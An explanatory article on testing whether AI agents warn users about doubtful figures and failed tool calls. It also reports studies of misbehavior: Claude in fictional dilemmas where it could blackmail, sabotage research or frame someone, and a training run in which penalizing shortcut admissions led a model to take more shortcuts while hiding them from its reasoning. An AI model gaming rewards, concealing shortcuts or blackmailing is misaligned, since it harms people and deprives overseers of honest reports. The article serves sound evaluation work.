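The choice of marker can also hide a large effect. In one experiment, Gurram changed a detail of the first tool request, such as asking for Manchester's weather instead of London's. When a program marked the answers, this change raised the share of wrong answers by 22 percentage points. When three AI judges voted on the same answers, the rise was 2.5 points, mainly because they marked about two thirds of the answers as wrong with or without the change. It is therefore better to have software mark the numbers and to use an AI judge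 only for the wording of warnings.

### Checking claims about tools

When a reply mentions a calculator, the tester can check the reply against the log, where the software records which tools ran, with what inputs and results. Gurram's program checks whether the agent called the right tools with the right inputs, whether any changes it made were correct, and whether the tools' output supports each value in the answer.

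Each check finds errors that the others miss. Suppose a model has a calculator work out the yearly payment on the loan and divide it by twelve. The calculator returns $1,816.22, so a search for that number in the log would pass the answer, but a check of the inputs would reject it. If the inputs are correct but the model miscopies the result, the input check would miss the error and the search would catch it.

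Matching the numbers in an answer to those returned by tools needs some care, because it can raise false alarms. The program that withheld answers containing numbers no tool had returned withheld 62 answers, and only 24% of them were wrong, a lower share than among the model's answers in general. This was partly because it flagged list numbering and parts of dates. Rounding would cause similar false alarms, since "about $1,800" is a fair report of $1,798.65.

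Testers can also use logs to test warnings about failures. They can make the calculator time out in some runs, then count how many replies mention the timeout. A required status line would make counting easier, but it would also remind the model to report the failure. The test should therefore include runs without a status line unless the finished product will always use one.

### Why a good result may not last

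Testers can easily overestimate how well a model warns users if they ask it how confident it is, because many models give a useful percentage when asked and say nothing otherwise. Claude Sonnet 4's wording separated right from wrong answers far better when Tao and colleagues told it to hedge if unsure, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that models abstained more when an instruction described when to do so. It is worth testing a model both with and without such prompts. If it warns well only when prompted, the developer may be able to fix the problem by adding an instruction. If it warns badly either way, it probably needs more training or better tools.

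Results can also fail to carry over to new subjects. The RLCR model's stated percentages were almost perfectly calibrated on the kind of question it was trained on, but much less reliable on unfamiliar kinds. A developer who trains a model on loans and taxes should therefore keep at least one whole subject, such as electrical circuits, for testing only. The setting can matter as much as the subject. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models used plain conversations, which had been enough for chat but not for tasks where the model used tools.

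Kutasov and colleagues also describe training a model on cases like those in their test, which put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenes in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate of bad behavior only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in those scenes also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more examples to about 1%.

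But this training did not reduce bad behavior in separate audits that covered other situations. It had nearly removed the symptom the test could detect but left much of the underlying problem, so the test had become less useful. Training on another set of examples, in which users faced the dilemma and Claude advised them, worked as well on the original test with about 1/28 of the text. The resulting model also did better in an audit.

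These experiments concerned ethics, so they are only indirect evidence about warnings. Still, a model could plausibly learn to warn about the six-digit sums in a test and remain silent about an outdated tax threshold. Kutasov and colleagues accept that training directly on a narrow fault can be sensible, and a mortgage lender might reasonably do it for loan payments. The lender would then need to test the model on new questions, preferably of a different type. Training examples that explain why a figure is doubtful might also generalize better than examples that only contain a warning, but these studies did not test that.

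### Penalizing an admission

Training can also remove the evidence that a test relies on. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, that applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common during training, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

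Suppose that the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that the 26% is a rise in their number. The model would have mentioned about 89 of 100 shortcuts at the start and about 80 of 126 by the end. Someone who counted only the admissions would have seen a modest improvement while the behavior got worse.

In a similar run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty had made the model stop mentioning them, though it comes from one small run.

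The same thing could happen to warnings. If users give lower ratings to replies that include "I did this without a calculator", and the developer trains on those ratings, the model can get higher ratings either by using the calculator or, more easily, by leaving out the sentence. To avoid this, a developer can penalize the wrong number but not the admission, or reward the admission separately, as OpenAI did with confessions.

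A tester can check whether fewer warnings mean fewer errors by measuring errors independently of the model's warnings, using an answer key for the numbers and a log for the tools. If a new version gives 100 warnings where the old one gave 250, but both get 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, the new version warns less without being more accurate.
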